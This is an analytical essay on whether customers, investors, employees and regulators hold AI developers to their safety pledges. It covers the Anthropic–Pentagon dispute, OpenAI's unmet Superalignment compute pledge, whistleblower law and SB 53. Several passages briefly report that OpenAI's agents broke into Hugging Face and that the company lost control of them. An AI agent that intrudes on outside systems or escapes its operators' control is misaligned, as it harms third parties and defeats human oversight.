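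Some customers may also care about how AI affects the public. General opinion polls are a poor measure of how many would act on this concern, because someone can be worried about AI and still use the most capable chatbot. A better survey would ask people to choose between services that differ in price, quality and whether the developer kept its safety promises. Their choices would show how much money or quality they would give up for a developer that keeps its word. But people tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay, so records of actual purchases and cancellations would be better evidence.

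### A buyer that punished a company for keeping its limits

The largest test of customers' reactions so far began with a military contract. Anthropic signed the $200 million deal with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The deal's terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

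Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, based on the appeals court's opinion, that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February the company refused.

The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger government systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

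Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.

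On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

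The contract's entire value was only about 4 percent of the $4.8 billion in revenue that Martin Cid Magazine reports for Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. But Anthropic executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars, CGTN (2026) reported in April. That month the appeals court agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In weighing that harm, however, the court called it a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

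The punishment could also lead buyers who don't object to Anthropic's limits to stop using its products. MeriTalk explained that after preliminary rulings in San Francisco in March and Washington in April, contractors couldn't use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a cautious contractor, stopping entirely may be simpler than making sure that nobody uses Claude on a military project.

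The Pentagon's threat counts as part of the temptation in the earlier formulas, because giving up the limits would have saved the contract and avoided the designation. Anthropic resisted a temptation that could have been worth billions, which is stronger evidence of commitment than keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice. But other developers may have learned that it is safer never to set such limits.

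Anthropic's refusal is much weaker evidence about its other pledges. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published the policy that removed its pledge to pause development. Within one week, the company kept two limits on military use at considerable risk to its business and dropped its best-known safety pledge.

The limits on military use were also narrower than some admirers may have realised, since they allowed AI-assisted targeting (Krishan, 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

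### Downloads and deletions

Consumers reacted within a day. After OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Republic World (2026) reported that new ChatGPT downloads fell 13 percent that day and another 5 percent on Sunday. It also reported that Claude's downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and then 51 percent. That week Claude passed ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

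So some customers will switch for reasons other than price and quality. It is less clear how many did, because the published figures are percentage changes from an unstated baseline. Sensor Tower also reports that the average daily uninstall rate from 28 February to 3 March was 200 percent higher than in the previous 30 days. If this means that deletions tripled for four days, OpenAI lost about as many extra users as it normally loses in eight days. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*.

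Deleting the app also doesn't necessarily reduce revenue, because many people use ChatGPT for free and deletion doesn't by itself cancel a subscription. The threat of losing customers is a strong deterrent only if they stay away, and a few days of figures can't show whether they did.

These customers were reacting to a military agreement. OpenAI hadn't skipped a test or released a dangerous model without promised safeguards, so the figures don't measure the effect of a broken safety pledge. Some people may have acted out of opposition to the war or to the Trump administration, and others may have tried Claude because it was suddenly in the news.

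OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex earlier that month is a closer example of an alleged breach, since the Midas Project accused the company of ignoring its own framework. Sensor Tower reports that deletions changed by an ordinary average of 9 percent from day to day in the 30 days before the Pentagon agreement, so far fewer ChatGPT users probably responded to the Codex dispute than to the agreement. The comparison is rough, because Codex is a tool for programmers and few people who use ChatGPT on their phones probably heard of the dispute.

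Anthropic's own breakthrough in downloads came only days after it dropped its pledge to pause. New customers more than replaced any who may have left over that decision. Customers who objected also had few alternatives, because Anthropic's main rivals had weakened or abandoned their own pledges to pause. In Han and colleagues' race model, exposure deters unsafe play more effectively when customers can switch to a safer competitor. The Pentagon dispute met that condition unusually well, because people could see that the companies behind two similar products had made opposite choices.

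An experiment could separate consumers' reactions to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms from their reactions to its decision to drop the pause pledge. Researchers could randomly assign chatbot users to read about the first decision, the second, or neither. They could then offer everyone a discounted subscription to either Claude or ChatGPT and compare what each group bought over the next few months. If reading about the dropped pledge made no difference, publicizing such decisions more widely would be unlikely to deter developers by reducing their consumer sales.

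### Business customers

Martin Cid Magazine reports that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter, more than double the first quarter's total, and that much of its growth has come from businesses and developers using Claude's programming tools. So neither the government's designation nor the loss of the pause pledge stopped sales from growing very quickly, though either could still have reduced them. If Anthropic would otherwise have sold 5 percent more, it would have lost more than $500 million in revenue, and no one could tell from the published total.

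Product quality seems to have had a more visible effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue growth at 45 percent and links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' models. That is one commentator's interpretation, but it fits the worry that developers gain more from a better model than from a better safety record.

Large business customers could effectively enforce a developer's safety commitments. Ortutay reports that Anthropic depends on a few customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, for a large part of its revenue, and that the company warns investors that losing even one could hurt it. Unlike ordinary subscribers, such a customer could ask for an independent inspection before renewing its contract, or write a safety pledge into the contract and sue if the developer broke it.

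But a customer with that much influence won't necessarily use it to promote safety. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, and both companies want capable models. The Pentagon used its influence as a buyer to demand fewer restrictions.

### What investors have rewarded

Investors may know more than customers, since a company raising billions of dollars has to answer their questions, but they are less likely to object to a breach. A pause costs shareholders money, so they may welcome the end of a pledge to pause unless they expect dropping the pledge to lead to accidents, lawsuits or lost sales.

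Anthropic's valuation rose sharply while its pledge to pause grew weaker. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts the valuation at about $4 billion in September 2023, when the company first made the pledge. Anthropic raised money at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, the month it removed the pledge. By the end of May, investors valued it at $965 billion, including $65 billion of new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

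Lower safety grades didn't stop Anthropic's valuation from rising either. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because the company's new policy had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. It cut the score to 1.7 a year later. Between those cuts, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

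These figures show that a company can weaken its pledges and still attract a great deal of money, but not whether investors disapproved. Excluding the new money, Anthropic was worth $900 billion in May, and its revenue had more than doubled since the first quarter. If dropping the pledge had lowered its value by 5 percent, the loss would have been roughly $47 billion, but nobody could have detected it amid such a large increase.

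Economists usually look for this kind of effect with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then calculate the part of the movement on the day of the news that the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the company's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly its shares respond to the market. If shares reliably fell by more than expected when a breach became public, investors would add to the penalty for breaking a pledge.

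The method requires a publicly traded share price, which Anthropic didn't have when it dropped its pledge. Its valuations at funding rounds don't isolate the effect of weakening a pledge, let alone breaching one, because the Pentagon dispute and a boom in programming tools also happened between rounds.

Google, Meta and Microsoft have long been publicly traded, but they also have very large businesses besides AI models. If the unexplained part of a company's daily return has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a single piece of news has to move the share price by about 3 percent to stand out. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is $60 billion, far more than a disputed safety evaluation would plausibly cost it.

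Researchers could detect smaller effects by averaging over many breaches, if they knew when investors learned of each one. They would also have to separate news of a breach from news about the model. If critics accuse a developer of skipping safety tests on the day it announces a powerful new model, its shares might rise because of the model even if investors dislike the accusation.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little influence except through the share price. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, a trust can choose most of the board. A company run by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to keep or abandon a pledge. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial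 interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This gives them some legal room to accept a costly delay.

Investors could also refuse to provide more money. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so the threat wasn't immediate. But that money would cover only about 15 percent of its computing commitments, and customers, investors or both will have to pay for the rest.

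### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to disclose the risks to their business. Ortutay counts 93 pages of such warnings in Anthropic's filing. Several concern reputation. The company says its models could improve faster than it can put adequate safeguards in place, leading to accidents, government intervention or a damaged reputation. It also warns that a serious accident involving any developer's advanced AI could turn the public against the whole industry.

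If that is right, AI companies partly share a reputation, so a careless developer bears only part of the reputational damage it causes, much like a careless franchisee in a restaurant chain. Its rivals bear the rest, which gives them a reason to watch it and to support rules that bind everyone.

The filing also treats Anthropic's caution as a financial risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's public positions on AI safety might also bring political backlash and worse treatment in government contracts. Anthropic told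 investors it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

### When a pledge becomes a statement to investors

The State of AI points out that, before the filing, warning about extreme risks had few drawbacks for Anthropic and helped set it apart from competitors. In a prospectus, the same warnings carry legal liability. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document contains an important false statement or leaves out something needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, but for later statements they usually have to show that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

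This can make a secret breach more expensive. Suppose a company tells investors that it follows its safety framework when it doesn't. If the truth comes out and the shares fall, it may have to pay damages as well as losing trust. With damages of L, and assuming that a developer that kept its pledge never has to pay, the earlier condition becomes

g ≤ δ(p−q)V + δpL

At the values used earlier (v = 1, δ = 0.9, p = 0.3 and q = 0.05), a temptation of 2 exceeds the limit of 1.55. Damages worth about 1.7 periods of trust would be enough to deter that breach too.

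Liability depends on investors' losses, though. If investors don't mind a breach, the share price won't fall and they will have little to claim. If the breach lets the company launch a profitable model early, the price may even rise. Members of the public who face greater danger can't sue under these rules unless they also bought shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes a similar complaint about the filing's contents and calls for a second kind of prospectus covering the risks to everyone else.

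The law also punishes misleading statements rather than broken promises. A company that intends to keep a pledge, later changes its mind and promptly tells investors has usually not deceived them. Liability therefore makes it riskier to break a pledge secretly or publish a misleading changelog, but adds little risk to revising a pledge openly. Consumer-protection law can create a similar risk for false claims to customers.

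US courts generally treat vague claims, such as a statement that a company takes safety seriously, as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A claim that the company has tested every model for a particular danger is much easier to prove false. Lawyers therefore have a reason to replace specific pledges with vague ones in a prospectus, and to warn that the company may fail to meet any specific pledges that remain.

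But warnings don't protect a company that already knows of a problem, since courts have held that warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. These rulings give companies a reason to check their public statements against their internal records. They may also have influenced what Anthropic told investors about its research-acceleration threshold shortly before the share sale.

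A developer could use this liability to make a pledge more credible. In each annual report, it could state whether it had followed its safety framework for the whole year and list every exception. A false statement would expose it to lawsuits even if the framework wasn't legally binding. The developer could still revise the framework, but falsely claiming to follow the current version would be much riskier.

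## Employees: resignations, letters and whistleblowing

Employees may see a breach happen, even one that no scorecard would record, while customers and investors usually hear about breaches from the press or the developer. Employees also have a lot of leverage relative to their number, because few people can do their jobs and rival companies want to hire them.

Employees don't fit the models' description of a short-run player well, because many have reasons to look ahead. An AI researcher may own shares that pay off only years from now, hope for a long career at the company, and believe the world will be safer if the company wins the AI race. Looking ahead may make employees better at enforcing commitments, but owning shares also gives them some of the developer's incentive to breach them. If an employee holds $5 million in shares and a breach raises the company's value by 2 percent, the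 employee gains $100,000. Employees who resign in protest would also give up their unvested shares.

Staff can defeat a board when enough of them act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the staff rebelled. Altman got his job back, and several of the directors who had removed him stepped down (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). But the employees used their power to keep a leader, not to enforce a safety pledge.

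### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than humans, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

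The pledge was also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If it meant the last, nobody could have shown before mid-2027 that OpenAI had broken it. But even 5 percent a year would have been more than twice what the team reportedly got, if both figures refer to the same stock of computing power.

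The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike's departure comes close to a resignation over a broken pledge, although in the posts Kahn quotes he mentions the shortage but not the promised 20 percent.

After the resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team instead of providing its chips, and moved its remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. Other safety researchers also left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". The reputational argument predicts this loss of trust, but he was describing the company's general conduct. By that August, Fortune (2024)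 could name eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman.

### The price of speaking out

The team must have known about the missing chips for months, but the public learned of them only ten months after the pledge. Even then, Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares.

OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and told them they would otherwise forfeit their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, reported that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz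 and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI backed down within about a week of Vox publishing Piper's report in May 2024. It told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that it also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it unless the promise was mutual. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision for doing so.

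OpenAI reversed this policy quickly, but it never restored the promised computing power. The theory suggests that it dropped the exit terms because detection was close to certain and the temptation to keep them was small. Leaked documents left little doubt about the terms, every employee with shares had a personal reason to object, and dropping the terms didn't delay any models. Giving the safety team a fifth of the company's chips, however, would have left fewer for products.

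In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers that worried the signatories weren't yet illegal. The letter was about employees' freedom to report danger, not about a broken safety pledge. In September 2025, California passed a law that addressed part of the complaint, though it isn't clear how much the letter contributed.

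### Protests in 2026

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week of each other in February 2026. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that they had worked on safeguards and warned of AI's risks. They left before 24 February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so they weren't reacting to the announcement, and their departures didn't prevent it.

A much larger group acted in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By one count, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development if necessary. The signatories argued that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own pledge. They did not accuse any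 company of breaking a pledge.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. That makes the statement more influential with governments but weaker as a threat to the companies, since staff were asking for something that some of their bosses also wanted. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the statement. The incidents with their own agents gave the companies at least as good a reason to pause.

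In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He objected to the companies' basic strategy, which a company could pursue while keeping every pledge.

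Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew as the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon's effect on Anthropic's policy is hard to isolate, because the company had paused some training before he resigned and gave security as its reason for delaying its next model in November.

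David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, then resigned in early October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". This also criticizes how the company works in general.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three people from its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.

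OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but didn't give details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer some of the allegations. Wang, for example, writes that she had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

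Either account could be true, or both could be partly true. A company that wanted to silence critics would probably accuse them of mishandling information, but employees who had mishandled it might sincerely think they were only doing their jobs. Other audiences therefore don't automatically learn what employees know, because they have to decide whom to believe.

The dispute also concerned a promise Altman had made publicly on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep the promise and feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to give METR less access, but they didn't accuse it of having already broken the promise. They also wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If so, the firings, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them, made future breaches less likely to be detected.

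### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, also protects some whistleblowers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a suspected violation of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Violations include departing from the company's own safety framework and making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. The law therefore gives a researcher who sees such a breach an alternative to staying silent or calling a journalist anonymously.

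Under California's AI law, only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the statute (on FindLaw) defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

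The act also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to the employee who made a report and quarterly updates to their board, so senior people can't easily claim later that they didn't know. According to FindLaw's text, the act forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, which would make it harder to use exit terms like OpenAI's to hide a breach from officials.

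The law doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, though LawAI notes that developers often use contractors to red-team models. It also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report. If the law had existed in 2024, a Superalignment researcher could probably have relied on it to report the missing chips only if OpenAI had put the 20 percent pledge in its framework or made a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risks.

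The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A lawsuit could cost the company more, but lawyers disagree about how much. LawAI thinks an employee could win damages. Tech Policy Press, however, criticises the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, and expects further litigation over what courts can award. A rule that shifts the burden of proof to the employer also helps employees.

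That rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues favour a Senate bill that would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. In June, two senators proposed a version that also covers contractors.

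Company whistleblowing policies can also help if employees trust them. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute found Meta's policy reasonable as written, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Institute urged Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had not published a policy, to do so.

### Whether a bad safety record makes hiring harder

If researchers prefer to work for careful companies, a developer that breaks its pledges should have to pay more to hire them or settle for less able ones. But safety researchers haven't moved only toward the company with the best safety grades. Leike and Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, while Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, and Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, after the Superalignment team had collapsed. Well-known safety researchers are also unlikely to be typical of the engineers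 who make up most of a developer's technical staff.

Job offers would be better evidence than resignations, because people also resign when their shares vest or a rival offers them more money. A researcher could compare how often candidates accepted offers from a developer and its rivals before and after news that the developer had broken a commitment, adjusting for pay. If the developer's acceptance rate didn't fall, even among candidates for safety jobs, the threat of losing recruits would probably be weak.

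Even if researchers prefer careful employers, breaking a safety commitment might not cost a developer much. Suppose it employs 500 researchers at $1 million a year each, and they would want 10 percent more to work for a company they distrusted. A breach that lost their trust would cost it $50 million a year, about as much as Anthropic's revenue every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

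Losing a few exceptional people could hurt a developer far more. Dario Amodei was a safety lead at OpenAI. Tech Brew recounts that his top safety demand in 2019 was a clause committing OpenAI to stop competing with any rival closer to building advanced AI safely, and to assist that rival. As OpenAI closed its investment deal with Microsoft, he discovered that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a rival. Whatever his reasons for leaving, he went on to lead Anthropic, one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

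### When the objectors leave

A resignation punishes the developer and lets the former employee describe past breaches more freely, but it also removes someone who might have noticed or resisted the next one. Suppose ten employees know about a breach and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 65 percent. If the six who care most have already resigned, and the other four are no more likely to speak than before, that chance falls to 34 percent. With the earlier values (v = 1, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.05), the largest temptation that reputation can deter falls from about 3.7 to 1.8.

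Superalignment offers some evidence of this effect. Kahn's sources said that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its share of computing power. But one source also said the shortage had begun before Sutskever's break with Altman, so his influence evidently hadn't been enough to end it.

Staff who stay can also apply pressure, as Hubinger did, and Holden Karnofsky credits internal pressure with improving Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse. A developer can also replace the people it loses. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by July 2026, so the company still had many people willing to express concern in public after the departures of 2024. However, OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed, and joining him took less courage than reporting a breach would.

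A researcher who moves to another developer may still make AI safer there. But if concerned researchers gradually move to the more careful companies, the developers most likely to break their pledges will have the fewest employees who would object.

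## Regulators: how governments use the pledges

A government can order a developer to hand over documents, so it doesn't have to wait for an employee to speak up about a breach. It can also fine the developer or restrict its products. So far, governments have used safety pledges in three ways. Legislators consider them when deciding whether a law is necessary, law enforcers hold developers to what they have published, and the White House has brought companies together to make new pledges.

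### Pledging to head off a law

Companies sometimes promise good behaviour so that legislators won't regulate them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for companies that pollute. People who want a strict law have to organise and lobby for it, which takes money and effort. If the companies first clean up enough on their own, a law would add too little to justify the effort.

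A simplified example shows how much companies must do voluntarily to head off a campaign for a law. Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the public, and the campaign would cost 20 and succeed half the time. Companies must then provide 60 of the benefit, because a half chance of winning the remaining 40 is worth 20, which only matches the campaign's cost. If the chance of success falls to a quarter, they need to provide only 20. At a fifth or less, they don't need to provide anything, because the campaign isn't worth more than its cost even with the full 100 at stake.

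Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members. They took larger membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. But legislators can measure pollution more easily than they can check whether a developer tested a model properly. If they can't tell a kept pledge from a broken one, making the pledge may be enough to prevent a law.

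In the United States, the threat of a federal law has been weak for most of 2026. In March, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level, according to The Midas Project. In September, the vice president still praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Two members of Congress, one from each party, did circulate a draft federal bill in June.

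The model predicts that developers will take their pledges less seriously when the threat of legislation fades. Several did weaken their frameworks during this period, but competition was also intensifying, and nobody has shown that the fading threat was the cause.

Developers sometimes support regulation. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would draw on recent and pending laws in California, New York and Illinois (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

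One possible reason is that a law also applies to rivals. OpenAI was already paying for stricter security, which Fortune (2026) noted can be expensive, so a law requiring similar measures might cost its competitors more than it cost OpenAI. That motive is selfish, but such a law also addresses the complaint that a developer acting alone only falls behind.

### Laws that bind developers to their own words

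California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, depending on how serious it is.

SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the developer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law therefore makes parts of a voluntary pledge legally binding but does not set how demanding the pledge should be.

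New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise requires developers to publish and follow a framework. It takes effect in 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by directly requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's Code of Practice offers one way to comply, and developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write and follow a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies either way. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and a company that earned that much every quarter could be fined up to about $2 billion.

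California's fines are too small to deter much by themselves. In the earlier example, trust worth $6.4 million per period was just enough to deter a developer from skipping $10 million of safety work. Adding a $1 million fine, payable only if outsiders detect the breach, raises that $10 million limit by only $270,000.

Investigators could have a much larger effect by giving everyone else better information. If their access to internal records raised the detection rate from 30 to 50 percent and cut the false-alarm rate from 5 to 2 percent, the same trust would deter a breach worth about $23 million. This works only if investigators publish what they find and customers or other audiences care about it.

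The requirement to justify changes makes silent revisions riskier. At best, it would have the same effect as an archive that records every revision, because a developer that is tempted enough could still weaken its framework openly and publish a justification that few people find convincing.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The dispute concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to show how it meets its legal obligations in California and Europe. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories of risk:

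- hacking
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI must assign a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier requires different safeguards. By mid-September it had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without mentioning the tiers in any of their safety reports.

OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which was not its legal compliance document. The Midas Project points out that this framework doesn't assess loss of control. That is a serious gap because OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July.

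OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. But in this reply OpenAI didn't explain how it dealt with loss of control, which appears only in the newer document.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, since the safety reports show only that outsiders couldn't see any. SB 53 separately requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so OpenAI might have broken the law even if it did assign the tiers. As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, much depends on how to read a document that OpenAI wrote itself, but an Attorney General can now demand the internal records and ask a court to decide.

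Three violations would cost at most $3 million, or about 0.0004 percent of the $730 billion valuation that the Midas Project cites for OpenAI. But including four numbers in a safety report would also cost almost nothing, so OpenAI had little to gain by omitting them unless a high tier would have required expensive safeguards. Carelessness or a different reading of the document therefore seems at least as likely as a calculated breach. A larger fine would do more to prevent carelessness than to resolve a disagreement about what the document requires.

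California did take action against OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena at the end of September as part of an investigation into the attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, and its introduction doesn't mention the missing tiers.

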